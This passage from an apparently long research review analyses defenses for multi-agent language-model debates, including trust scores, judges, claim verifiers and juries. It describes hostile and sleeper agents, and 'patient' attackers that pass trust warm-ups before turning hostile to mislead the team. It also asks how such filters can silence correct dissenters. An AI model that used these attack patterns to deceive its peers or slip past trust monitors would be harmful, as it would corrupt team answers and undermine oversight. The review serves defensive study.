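
A plain majority vote beat credibility scores on grade-school mathematics, even though most of the agents were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the scores' weaker result to the judge's errors in assigning contributions to mathematical reasoning. Hostile agents occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, so the majority was not always wrong. The researchers acknowledged that attackers trained to deceive might be harder to sway.

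The method depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama-3.2-3B as the judge cut the Qwen teams' accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 54%, and the weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. On 50 programming problems, GPT-4o mini often rewarded faulty code even though it had the reference solution and the tests. Teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16% of those problems, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues noted that a stronger judge might fix this, but that giving the task directly to that judge might then be better.

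### Learning to recognize bad arguments

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, gave each protected agent its own small judge, a Qwen2.5-3B model that scores incoming messages. They trained it on transcripts of debates under simulated attack, using known solutions to label the responses as correct or misleading. For a correct response $x^+$ and a misleading one $x^-$ in the same context $q$, the main part of the training minimizes

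$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(q,x^+) - R(q,x^-)\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct response gets a much higher score.

In each round of a debate, a protected agent ranks all messages by this score and blacklists the $k$ lowest-ranked senders. It ignores them for the rest of the debate, even if their later messages are good. Each protected agent keeps its own list, so other agents may still listen to the senders it ignores.

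The rule blacklists the $k$ lowest-ranked agents in the first round, even if every agent is honest and correct. An agent that misreads the question in round one and corrects itself in round two stays blacklisted, as does a correct dissenter whose first message the small model misjudged.

In teams with five harmless and three hostile agents, SentinelNet raised average accuracy from 70% to 90% over three rounds against persuasive attackers, and from 74% to 86% against a harder attack absent from the training data. Without an attack, accuracy was 97% to 98%. Feng and Pan wrote that SentinelNet detected hostile agents almost perfectly after two rounds, but in their comparison across six sets of questions, detection accuracy was 85.9% to 92.1%. The filter wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of harmless agents. If that rate applies to each debate, a team with five harmless agents loses one of them in about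 half of its debates.

Because the labels come from known solutions, the training does not directly penalize disagreement, but it may do so indirectly. In the simulated attacks, one or two of every five agents were hostile, so misleading answers usually came from a minority. The model also reads a summary of the preceding discussion, and it could have learned that a message contradicting the summary is probably bad. The test teams also had a hostile minority, so the reported error rates would look good whether the model detects wrong answers or merely unpopular ones.

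### Checking claims one by one

A verifier that looks for outside evidence avoids that confusion. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a defense against false claims that agents repeat to one another until the whole team accepts them. The system splits each answer into individual claims, checks each claim, and calculates the share $H_i$ of agent $i$'s claims that are unsupported and incorrect. The agent's weight in the final vote is

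$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda H_i},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly false claims count. If $H_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system isolates the agent. The weight depends on the agent's recent claims and not on a long record, so an agent that stops making false claims regains it.

This can greatly help a lone correct agent, but only if the verifier is right where the majority is wrong. With $\lambda = 4$, an agent whose every claim is false keeps a fifth of a vote, so one agent with only true claims outvotes four such agents.

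Jamshidi tested six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on 1,317 factual questions, with five rounds of discussion. Switching the parts of the defense on separately under attack gave these results:

| Defense | Accuracy | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 11.8% |
| Isolation only | 82.9% | 10.4% |
| Trust weights only | 83.6% | 9.7% |
| Verification only | 84.4% | 8.9% |
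| Trust weights and verification | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| All three | 86.7% | 7.2% |

Verification helped most on its own and isolation least, but adding isolation to the other two still gained 1.4 points. The tables in Jamshidi's paper sometimes give different values for what appears to be the same setup (one lists the full defense at 86.0% accuracy), so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

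The isolation threshold shows a cost of removing agents:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Accuracy | False claims | Disabled agents, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84.1% | 6.1% | 1.92 |
| 0.20 | 86.7% | 7.2% | 1.21 |
| 0.30 | 85.4% | 8.9% | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 83.9% | 10.4% | 0.31 |

Tightening the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 reduced false claims, but it disabled another 0.7 agents on average and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Jamshidi attributed the drop in accuracy to reduced participation. Some of the newly disabled agents probably had something useful to contribute, although the experiment did not record whether they were right or disagreed with the majority.

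Even the best threshold is strict for short answers. The agents made about 2.7 claims per answer, and at $\tau = 0.20$ a single rejected claim isolates an agent that made fewer than five. Checked against human judgments of 1,000 claims, the verifier had a false-positive rate of 4.1%. If this means that it rejects 4.1% of true claims, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three true claims would have about a 12% chance of being isolated. These random errors are no more likely to affect a correct dissenter than any other agent, but isolating the dissenter may remove the only right answer from the discussion.

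Jamshidi also reversed some of the verifier's decisions at random. With 20% reversed, accuracy was 82.4%, slightly above the 81.2% of an undefended team. With 30% reversed, it was 79.8%, worse than having no defense. Consistent errors would be more harmful than random ones, because a verifier that accepts the same myth as the majority would reject the dissenter's claim every time and accept the others'.

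One part of the system does work against disagreement as such. After checking an agent's claims, the algorithm decides at random whether to pass its answer to each neighbor, with a probability of

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\beta_1 c_j - \beta_2 D_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij}),$$

where $c_j$ is the sender's confidence, $D_{ij}$ is the difference in meaning between the two agents' answers, and $S_{ij}$ reflects the sender's position in the network. With all three coefficients set to 1, a confidence of 0.9 and a position value of 0.5, an answer close to the receiver's ($D = 0.1$) gets through 79% of the time and a very different one ($D = 0.9$) 62% of the time. These values are invented, but for any positive $\beta_2$ a dissenter reaches fewer of the agents it disagrees with, even after every one of its claims has passed the check.

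### Fellow agents as the jury

Other systems have no known answers or outside evidence to rely on. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses agents from the same team as judges. It targets sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger turns them hostile. A fast model screens each instruction between agents and passes doubtful ones to a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise. Each juror votes on whether the instruction is harmful, and its vote is weighted by its trust score times its stated confidence.

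The verdict changes the sender's trust, which is roughly the share of favorable evidence in its record. Unfavorable verdicts count many times as much as favorable ones. Suppose an agent has 20 favorable verdicts and one unfavorable verdict counts tenfold. Its trust drops from 1 to $20/30 = 0.67$, and it needs another 170 favorable verdicts to return to 0.95. With five unfavorable verdicts instead of one, its trust would be 0.29. Li and colleagues gave 0.3 as an example threshold, below which the system would isolate the agent and replace it with a fresh copy without its memory.

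The asymmetry is sensible against sleeper agents, which could otherwise build up enough trust to survive launching an attack. The system blocked more than 86% of attacks under hostile conditions, excluding malicious requests that the underlying models refused on their own. The jury judges whether an instruction is dangerous, not whether an answer is right, so ordinary disagreement about an answer need not lower an agent's trust. A correct dissenter is at risk when the jury misreads an unusual instruction, such as one to undo work that everyone else has approved. An unfavorable verdict then lowers the dissenter's trust and the weight of its vote on later juries, and if its trust falls far enough, it can no longer serve on them. The remaining jurors are more likely to share the original misjudgment. Replacing the agent keeps its role filled but discards the memory that may have led it to dissent.

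### How a lower weight changes the others' beliefs

A trust weight can also act during the discussion, by making the other agents pay less attention to a message. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, described this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people revise their opinions in groups. Let $b_i(t)$ be the probabilities that agent $i$ gives to the possible answers in round $t$, and $s_i$ its view before the discussion. The next belief is

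$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Bigr].$$

The agent's stubbornness $\gamma_i$ determines how much of its starting view it keeps, and $\alpha_i$ determines how much of its current belief it keeps. The rest comes from its peers, each weighted by the trust $w_{ij}$, and these weights add up to 1.

Suppose a listener starts with a belief of 0.30 in the right answer and keeps half of it ($\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0$). Two peers hold beliefs of 0.2, and a correct dissenter holds 0.9. With equal weights the peers average 0.433, and the listener moves to

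$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.433 = 0.367.$$

If a trust system cuts the dissenter's weight to 0.1 and gives the other two 0.45 each, the peers average 0.27 and the listener moves to

$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.27 = 0.285.$$

The same message now leaves the listener further from the right answer than before the discussion. The effect reverses at a weight of one seventh, about 14%, where the dissenter exactly offsets the other two.

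Abedini and colleagues tested how well this formula describes language models, which do not calculate it when they read messages. They had six models discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report their beliefs after each round. The formula explained 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs when fitted to the full discussions, and 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds when fitted only to the earlier ones. It fit the smallest model least well.

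They then gave one of six agents a wrong answer and told it to defend that answer throughout. They measured how often harmless agents went from a right first answer to a wrong final one. This happened in 65% of cases when the attacker was at the center of a star-shaped network, 33% when all agents were connected to each other, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of the star.

To reduce the attacker's influence, Abedini and colleagues tested each agent on questions with known answers. In the warm-up version, the agents answered ten such questions before the main task. Each agent's trust was its accuracy squared, so 80% correct gave a trust of 0.64. Another version also updated trust on a random fifth of the later questions. The system scored only the answer an agent gave before reading its peers' messages. It attached the trust scores to the messages and told the agents to follow the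 answer with the most trust behind it instead of the most common one.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The "patient" attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and turned hostile afterward.

| Model | Ordinary attacker, no trust scores | Ordinary attacker, warm-up only | Patient attacker, warm-up only | Patient attacker, warm-up and later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
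| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Trust scores worked well against an attacker that was wrong from the start. Against the patient attacker, the warm-up scores were worse than no defense for all five models, and later updates repaired only part of the damage for three of them. With GPT-OSS-120B, harmless agents nearly always gave up a right answer for a wrong one with a high score attached, which shows how strongly a trust score can outweigh an argument. The same deference to scores would work against a correct dissenter with a low score.

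### Telling a liar from an agent that is right and will not yield

In the Friedkin-Johnsen formula, a stubborn liar and a stubborn correct dissenter look the same. Both have a $\gamma$ near 1 and keep repeating one answer. For a fully connected team of $N$ agents, Abedini and colleagues derived the share of the team's average final belief that comes from one agent that never changes its mind:

$$r_a = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w_a (N-1)\psi}{N\bigl(1-\psi(1-w_a)\bigr)},$$

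where $w_a$ is the weight that the others give this agent and $\psi$ is the pull of peers relative to an agent's own starting view. They derived it for an attacker, but no term depends on whether the stubborn agent is right. With six agents, $\psi = 0.5$ and an equal weight of 0.2, the share is 31%. Cutting the weight to 0.05 lowers it to 21%, of which 17 points are simply the agent's own belief. A defense that weakens a liar by this much weakens a correct dissenter equally if it gives both the same weight.

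The system can tell a reliable agent from a careless liar only by using questions with known answers. An agent that gets nine of ten right starts with a trust of 0.81, however stubborn it is, and one that gets them all wrong starts with zero. These scores don't show which agent is right on the question at hand.

Under this scheme, a correct dissenter can be outweighed in several ways. Ten questions are a small sample, so an agent with a true accuracy of 80% gets six or fewer right about 12% of the time, and then starts with a trust of at most 0.36. A specialist may also score poorly on general questions and still be the only agent that knows the answer in its own field. If it got five of ten right, its trust is 0.25, which gives it about 13% of the total weight against two generalists at 0.81 each. That is just below the turning point of one seventh in the example above, so the listener would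 drift very slightly away from the specialist's right answer.

The experiments do not show how often credibility scores lower the influence of a dissenter who is right. Abedini and colleagues measured attacks only on questions that all the harmless agents answered correctly when no attacker was present. On those questions the attacker was pushing a wrong answer, so discounting it was almost always the right choice. This design makes sense for measuring an attack, but it excludes cases where only a minority is right, so the results leave out the harm the defense can do in those cases.

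Abedini and colleagues suggested, as future work, that agents might estimate one another's stubbornness and adjust their trust accordingly. If stubbornness alone lowered trust, a correct dissenter could keep its weight only by joining the wrong majority. Testing agents on questions with known answers could make the estimate more useful. An agent deserves more trust for holding out if it does so mainly when it is right, but not if it does so just as often when it is wrong.

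## A three-model panel in which the minority was right in a quarter of split votes

Most tests of outlier filters do not record whether a silenced agent was right. In June 2026, Chuan He, Zebin Chen and colleagues introduced Minority Sentinel, a program that decides when to overturn a debating panel's majority vote, and they counted how often the minority was right. Their panel had no filter and no attacker, so its split votes came from ordinary disagreement between working models.

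### The panel and its splits

The panel consisted of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini's role was strict auditor, Gemini's was balanced analyst, and Claude's was intuitive challenger, with a note in its prompt that confident arguments could sometimes sway it. The agents answered each question independently, then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over two debate rounds.

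The debate prompts told the agents not to change an answer just because the others disagreed. That instruction may explain why 39% of the questions still had a two-to-one split, whereas one round of debate removed nearly all disagreement in the seven-model panel from *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026).

The questions came from six public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Split 2–1 | Minority right | Share of splits | Majority vote |
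|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96 | 33 | 14 | 42.4% | 71.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 253 | 115 | 54 | 47.0% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 137 | 76 | 16 | 21.1% | 70.8% |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 726 | 236 | 49 | 20.8% | 80.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 210 | 76 | 21 | 27.6% | 62.4% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 332 | 150 | 21 | 14.0% | 84.6% |
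| All | 1,754 | 686 | 175 | 25.5% | 74.3% |

Always picking the right side of a split would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. The majority was wrong on about 450 questions. On about 275 of those, no agent had the right answer, so no method of choosing among the three answers could have helped. Ma and Zhang (2026) found a similar limit in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, where they took 16 answers from a single model to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was among the 16 43% of the time, compared with 39% for the three-model panel.

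Three independent agents that are each right 74.5% of the time would also produce a rate of 25.5%, so the rate alone is not surprising. But a majority vote of those agents would be right about 84% of the time, and this panel's was right 74.3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the jury theorem assumes two options and most of these questions had more, but shared mistakes would produce such a shortfall.

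For an outlier filter, the variation between benchmarks matters more than the average. Under the earlier break-even formula, silencing an outlier that is right 25.5% of the time helps only if $b$, the chance that a wrong outlier misleads the group, is more than 34% of $c$, the chance that a right one corrects it. At the CommonsenseQA rate, $b$ would have to be more than 89% of $c$, and at the WinoGrande rate, more than 16%. The same filter could help on WinoGrande and do harm on CommonsenseQA. The results do not include $b$ or $c$, and they cover disputes that remained after debate, whereas a filter that acts before the debate would face a different set.

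### A suspiciously low score on school science

The panel did much worse on ARC than its members usually do alone. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 95.2% of 1,000 ARC questions correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 95.6%. The panel's vote scored 71.9%, and even a perfect choice between the two sides of every split vote would have raised that to only 86.5%.

The larger sample may have included easier questions, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. The 96 questions may have been unusually hard even for ARC-Challenge, or the role prompts, the debate or marking errors may have lowered the panel's score. MMLU shows no comparable gap. The two models scored 85.7% and 81.6% alone across all subjects, and the panel scored 80.9% on the science and mathematics part. The low ARC score is a reason not to treat 25.5% as the general rate at which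 a dissenting model is right, particularly since ARC had one of the two highest rates.

### How Minority Sentinel decides

Minority Sentinel acts only on splits, after the debate has ended:

1. It describes the debate with 22 numbers. Ten concern its course, such as how much agreement each side received. Four concern the vote itself. The last eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without seeing the correct answer. GPT-4o reports, for example, whether the minority brought new evidence, how many agents switched without a substantive reason, and how good each side's reasoning is on a scale from 1 to 5.
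2. A small classifier, LightGBM, converts these numbers into an estimated probability $P$ that the minority is right. LightGBM combines many simple decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. If $P$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program adopts the minority's answer. Otherwise the majority's answer stands.

The developers trained the classifier on splits with known answers. They divided the 686 splits into five parts and made predictions for each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

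They measured success by net gain. With $R$ right flips, which replace a wrong majority answer with a right one, $W$ wrong flips and $N$ questions in total,

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{R - W}{N}, \qquad \text{flip precision} = \frac{R}{R + W}.$$

Minority Sentinel made 39 right flips and 9 wrong ones, a net gain of $30/1754$, or 1.71 percentage points. By this accounting, a method raises accuracy only if more than half of its flips are right.

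| Method | Right flips | Wrong flips | Flip precision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 |
| One feature with a threshold | 7 | 3 | 70.0% | +0.23 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 24 | 12 | 66.7% | +0.68 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 |

The classifier recovered 22% of the right minorities, and its success depended little on how common they were. CommonsenseQA had the highest rate of right minorities, but the classifier found only 3 of the 54 there and made two wrong flips. On GSM8K it found 11 of 16 and made no wrong flips. In mathematics, a right minority often adds a missing step or points to a specific arithmetic error, which leaves evidence in the debate record. Common-sense questions often have several plausible answers, so right and wrong dissenters may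 argue in much the same way.

In six of the nine wrong flips, the lone agent was mistaken but behaved like a correct dissenter, holding its position, offering seemingly independent arguments or sounding confident. The developers attributed the other three to ambiguous questions on which both answers were defensible. GPT-4o-mini, the agent told to resist conformity, was the dissenter in six of the nine. Telling an agent to hold out may therefore preserve some right answers, but it also makes persistence a less reliable sign that the agent is right.

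### When trusting a minority works

Trusting every minority fails on this panel because most dissenters are wrong. A narrower rule can have the same problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a panel of three model judges that checked claims against evidence. In 27 cases the panel gave a definite verdict although the evidence conflicted, and in 13 of them one judge had flagged the conflict but was outvoted. Letting any judge block a verdict by reporting conflicting evidence caught more of these cases, but accuracy on claims that the evidence did settle fell from 78% to 67%.

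A minority veto can still work when developers know which way the majority tends to err. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check the outputs of other models, and they tended to approve too much. The largest error across six annotated generators was 2.8% when any four objections were enough to reject an output, compared with 14.8% when acceptance depended on eight of the 14 votes. The bias may not explain the whole difference, since missing responses hurt majority voting more than they hurt the veto. The veto also gives weight only to objections, which are rarer and more informative than approvals in such a panel. A split over a multiple-choice answer gives no similar indication of which side to favor.

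### Thresholds tuned on the answers

Minority Sentinel's gain of 1.71 points is probably higher than it would be on new questions. For each benchmark, the developers tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and, among those that overturned at most 5% of correct majorities, kept the one with the highest net gain. They chose these thresholds using the same predictions they then scored, although the classifier itself had not trained on the splits it was predicting.

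This procedure also makes the positive result on all six benchmarks less impressive. At a high enough threshold the program flips nothing and its net gain is zero, so the best threshold will rarely give a net loss. It will give a net gain if the minority happens to be right in the few splits with the highest estimated probabilities. On WinoGrande the chosen threshold was 0.94, and the program made one correct flip and no others. On TruthfulQA it made three flips.

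With one threshold for all benchmarks, the best net gain was 1.08 points, or 19 questions out of 1,754. That figure is still somewhat inflated, because the developers found the best common threshold, 0.81, on the same data. They had also compared six kinds of classifier on that data, with gains from 0.11 to 1.71 points, and LightGBM had the largest gain. But every common threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 produced a net gain, which would be unlikely if the features carried no information about who was right.

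Repeating the whole procedure with 20 random seeds gave gains between 1.31 and 2.00 points, so the result does not depend on a lucky seed, but all the runs used the same debates. The developers acknowledged the risk of overfitting on the small benchmarks and suggested confidence intervals or cross-validated thresholds for future work. Treating the 48 flips as independent trials gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 90% for the flip precision, without adjusting for the tuning.

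A team using the method on its own tasks would need a set of split votes with known answers to tune the threshold. The developers left tuning without such answers as an open problem.

### Flips between two wrong answers

If two agents answer 12, the third answers 15, and the right answer is 18, overturning the vote replaces one wrong answer with another and leaves accuracy unchanged. Ma and Zhang count such changes separately, and under their definitions a method improves accuracy whenever it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, even if fewer than half of its changes are corrections.

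The Minority Sentinel results have no category for splits in which both sides were wrong. For always trusting the minority, they list 175 right flips and 511 wrong ones, which add up to all 686 splits. Any split in which both sides were wrong must therefore count as a wrong flip. The developers also wrote that the majority was right in 74.5% of splits, which is true only if one side was right in every split.

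The benchmark totals allow for many splits in which both sides were wrong. On GSM8K, the majority vote was wrong on 40 of 137 questions, and the minority was right on 16 of these. On the other 24, the agents either agreed on a wrong answer or split with both sides wrong, so up to 24 of the 60 splits without a right minority could have had two wrong sides. If none did, the panel was right in 60 of its 76 splits (79%) but on only 37 of the 61 questions on which the agents agreed (61%). It would be strange for agents to do worse on arithmetic when they agree than when they disagree, which suggests that both sides were wrong in at least some of the splits.

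That inference is not certain, because WinoGrande shows a milder form of the same pattern. Its questions have only two options, so one side of every split must be right. The majority was right in 129 of 150 splits (86%) and on 152 of the 182 remaining questions (84%). Disagreement did not predict error on that benchmark, unlike in Kohli's panel, where accuracy was much lower when the judges disagreed.

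Given the totals across all six benchmarks, up to 242 of the 511 supposed wrong flips could be changes from one wrong answer to another. If all 242 were, always trusting the minority would lose 5.4 points instead of 19.2, so it would still be a bad rule.

The GPT-4o judge may have raised accuracy, even though it made 70 right flips and 94 that count as wrong. It did so if at least 25 of those 94 replaced one wrong answer with another, but the published totals don't show how many did. Minority Sentinel's own gain is more certain, because the developers reviewed its nine wrong flips and described the majority's answer as the accepted one in each.

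### A language model as the judge of splits

The judge in this comparison, GPT-4o, read the complete debate and chose an answer based on the quality of the reasoning. It recovered 40% of the correct minority answers, almost twice as many as the classifier, but it also overturned far more votes that the developers counted as right. Shu cites this result as a sign that intervening after a debate is hazardous.

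The developers attribute this to GPT-4o having the same knowledge gaps as the debating models. This is plausible, particularly for GPT-4o-mini, which comes from the same company. Choosing a judge from another company might not solve the problem, since the mixed panel that Kohli tested was equivalent to only about two independent votes, and changing the prompts or temperature made little difference.

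But the experiment doesn't separate shared ignorance from a lack of caution. The judge flipped 164 splits and the classifier 48. The classifier had learned from labeled examples, and its threshold was chosen to protect right majorities, whereas the judge had one prompt that didn't require it to be especially sure. Flipping 164 splits at random would have produced about 42 right flips. The judge made 70, so it had some ability to recognize a right minority.

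Another test by the developers supports the explanation based on caution. When the classifier used only GPT-4o's eight ratings, it made 17 right flips and 7 wrong ones, gaining 0.57 points. By the developers' count, GPT-4o's opinions hurt accuracy when they decided each split directly but helped when a tuned threshold limited their use to the clearest cases. Minority Sentinel still gained 1.43 points without those eight ratings, and 1.25 points with only the ten features about the course of the debate. The program therefore doesn't depend mainly on GPT-4o, although the full version requires an extra call to that model.

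Other experiments with model judges have given mixed results. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a judge picked the right answer in 6.7% of the cases where the minority was correct on grade-school mathematics, and in 72.7% of such cases on a set of competition problems. Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-120b choose among a much smaller model's five most common answers. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 on the development questions.

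Running code was a safer way to overturn a vote. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the problem and replaced the majority's answer when at least six of the programs returned the same alternative. This corrected 2.59 answers per 100 and made no right answers wrong. Requiring only five programs corrected 2.81 and made 0.67 wrong. These results come from a small number of distinct questions, and a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. The method also works only for questions that a computer can work out, which excludes most of CommonsenseQA.

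Requiring more agreement did not always make a flip more reliable. When Ma and Zhang used a more accurate model as a helper, 84% of its flips were corrections if seven of its eight responses had to agree, but only 54% were if all eight had to. The unanimous flips covered five questions, so the drop may be due to chance. Minority Sentinel's results on ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande also rest on few cases, with a total of nine flips across the three benchmarks.

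### Compared with the best model alone

Minority Sentinel starts from the panel's vote, and its developers did not compare it with the panel's best member working alone. Correcting a vote is of limited use if one of the voters would have done better alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%.

Ma and Zhang show that a large gain over a vote does not by itself justify combining models. They took the majority answer from 16 responses by a small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and let a stronger one, Qwen3-30B, override it when five of its eight responses agreed on a different answer. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. The stronger model alone scored 84.2% with 16 responses, and 84.0% with a vote over the eight responses used for the overrides. Neither score differs from the combination's by a statistically clear margin,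 but the small model's responses added computation without measurably improving accuracy.

With its correction, the Minority Sentinel panel scored about 76.0%. On the ARC questions it scored 77.1%, well below what two of its members scored alone on the larger ARC sample. Without single-model scores on the same 1,754 questions, we can't tell whether the panel did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 alone.

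Newer models would probably disagree less often on these benchmarks because they make fewer mistakes. In *Check The Scoreboard*, GPT-5 got 98.0% on ARC and 93.8% on MMLU. When they do split, the dissenter could be right more or less often than before. Stronger models may recognize a good objection during the debate, which would leave fewer correct minorities at the end. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more of their errors, and two models that make the same mistake can outvote a third that does not.

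## What happens to the remaining agents when dissenters are removed

When a filter isolates a correct dissenter, any other agent with the right answer loses an ally. People are much less likely to go along with a wrong majority when they have an ally. The psychologist Asch (1952) asked groups of eight to pick which of three lines matched the length of another. Only one member was a real participant, and the other seven had been told to give the same wrong answer on certain trials. According to FORRT's open textbook chapter *Conformity*, participants went along with the wrong answer 32% of the time, but only 5% of the time when one other member answered correctly.

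Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes another version of Asch's experiment, in which the ally answered correctly for a while, then announced an appointment and left the room. Participants still made errors after that, but fewer than when the ally stayed and joined the majority. An isolated agent resembles the ally who left. If agents reacted as people do, isolating a dissenter would do some harm to the agents that agreed with it, but less than if they saw it give in.

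### How many allies a model needs

Language models react differently. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) reports a version of Asch's experiment on twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone, and only questions it got right counted. It then saw the same question with the answers of seven scripted peers, each a single letter without reasoning. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. When one of the seven gave the right answer instead, the models adopted the wrong answer 14.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

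The average hides a difference by size. The table gives the share of trials in which models dropped a right answer for the majority's wrong one:

| Peers with the right answer, out of seven | Small models (up to 4B) | Medium models (7B to 14B) | Large models (27B and up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
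| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

With five allies, the large models' rate was 0.2%. Each additional ally helped these models, while small and medium ones changed little until close to a majority of their peers gave the right answer. The sample included only two small models and four large ones, so the shape of the curves matters more than the exact percentages.

Soffer and colleagues did not test a filter, but their figures can be used to roughly estimate the effect of one. Suppose five of eight agents are wrong and three are right, so that each right agent sees two allies. If a filter isolates one of the three, the other two each see only one ally. Based on the table, their rate of harmful conformity would rise by 4.0 points in small models, 2.0 in medium ones and 1.7 in large ones. With four agents on each side, losing one ally would raise the rate by 10.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points. If a right agent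 had only one ally, losing it would make small and medium models slightly less likely to conform. So isolating a single dissenter probably has a modest effect on the agents that agree with it, except when the two sides are nearly equal.

The larger estimates are probably too high, because the experiment replaced each lost ally with another wrong peer, whereas a filter only removes the ally. But other factors could make the harm greater. A real dissenter can give an argument, which may help its allies more than a letter does. Each model also conformed most on the tasks that the other models found hardest, and the minority is probably correct more often on hard questions. The experiment left out agents that start with a wrong answer and might learn from the dissenter.

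Reasoning before answering cut the average conformity rate without allies from 13.3% to 6.7%. With reasoning, the rate in small models fell gradually as allies were added, from 14.3% with none to 5.5% with five. Other experiments that Soffer and colleagues review had mixed results for single allies. On visual tasks, a small share of right answers among the peers was enough to reduce conformity, but on multiple-choice questions one right ally increased it in most of the models tested. In another experiment, a peer that broke the consensus with a different wrong answer also reduced conformity. Filtering out even a wrong dissenter may therefore make it harder for a right agent to keep its answer.

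### Leaving a dissenter visible but marked as untrusted

Downweighting can leave the dissenter's message in view with a low score attached, as in the trust system that Abedini and colleagues tested. In a relevant experiment, Soffer and colleagues labeled some peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited and others as lacking that status. When a wrong majority had the status, models adopted its answer 23.5% of the time. Adding one correct peer without the status raised that rate to 35.8%. With a correct peer who had the status, the rate was 20.6%, which was not clearly different from the rate with no ally.

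In that setting, a right answer from a distrusted source was worse than no right answer. If low trust scores have the same effect, openly downweighting a correct dissenter could push its allies toward the majority more than isolating it would. This is uncertain because the labels described safety, not accuracy, and the models had to answer without reasoning.

### When agents keep their disagreement to themselves

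An agent that conforms removes its own dissent from the discussion, much as a filter would. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of this in September 2026. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the public answers of others. The model combines four behaviors:

1. An agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability $c$, the withholding rate.
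2. After doing so, it adopts that answer privately with probability $a$, the internalization rate.
3. An agent that states its own answer reconsiders it with probability $\rho d$, where $d$ is the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
4. An agent that reconsiders reaches the right answer with probability $r$.

Consider a team in which nearly everyone is wrong. Right agents that speak up win converts at rate $\rho r$, but they also face a wrong majority and change to its answer at rate $\rho(1-r)$. The difference is the net correction rate, $\gamma = \rho(2r-1)$. In each round, the share of right agents is multiplied by

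$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The minority grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which happens when the withholding rate is below the critical value

$$c^{*} = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With $\rho = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and $c^{*}$ is about 0.55. A small minority with the right answer grows by 16% a round if agents withhold 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold 70% of the time. If agents never internalized what they stated, $c^{*}$ would be 1, so silence alone would not trap the team in a wrong answer. The result holds only if each agent sees at least three others.

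Mansuri and colleagues did not include a filter, but their equations make it easy to add one. Suppose a filter blocks a share $f$ of the right agents' messages, while those agents still read everyone else's. Right agents then win fewer converts but face the same pressure, and the net correction rate becomes

$$\gamma_f = \rho\bigl[(1-f)\,r - (1-r)\bigr].$$

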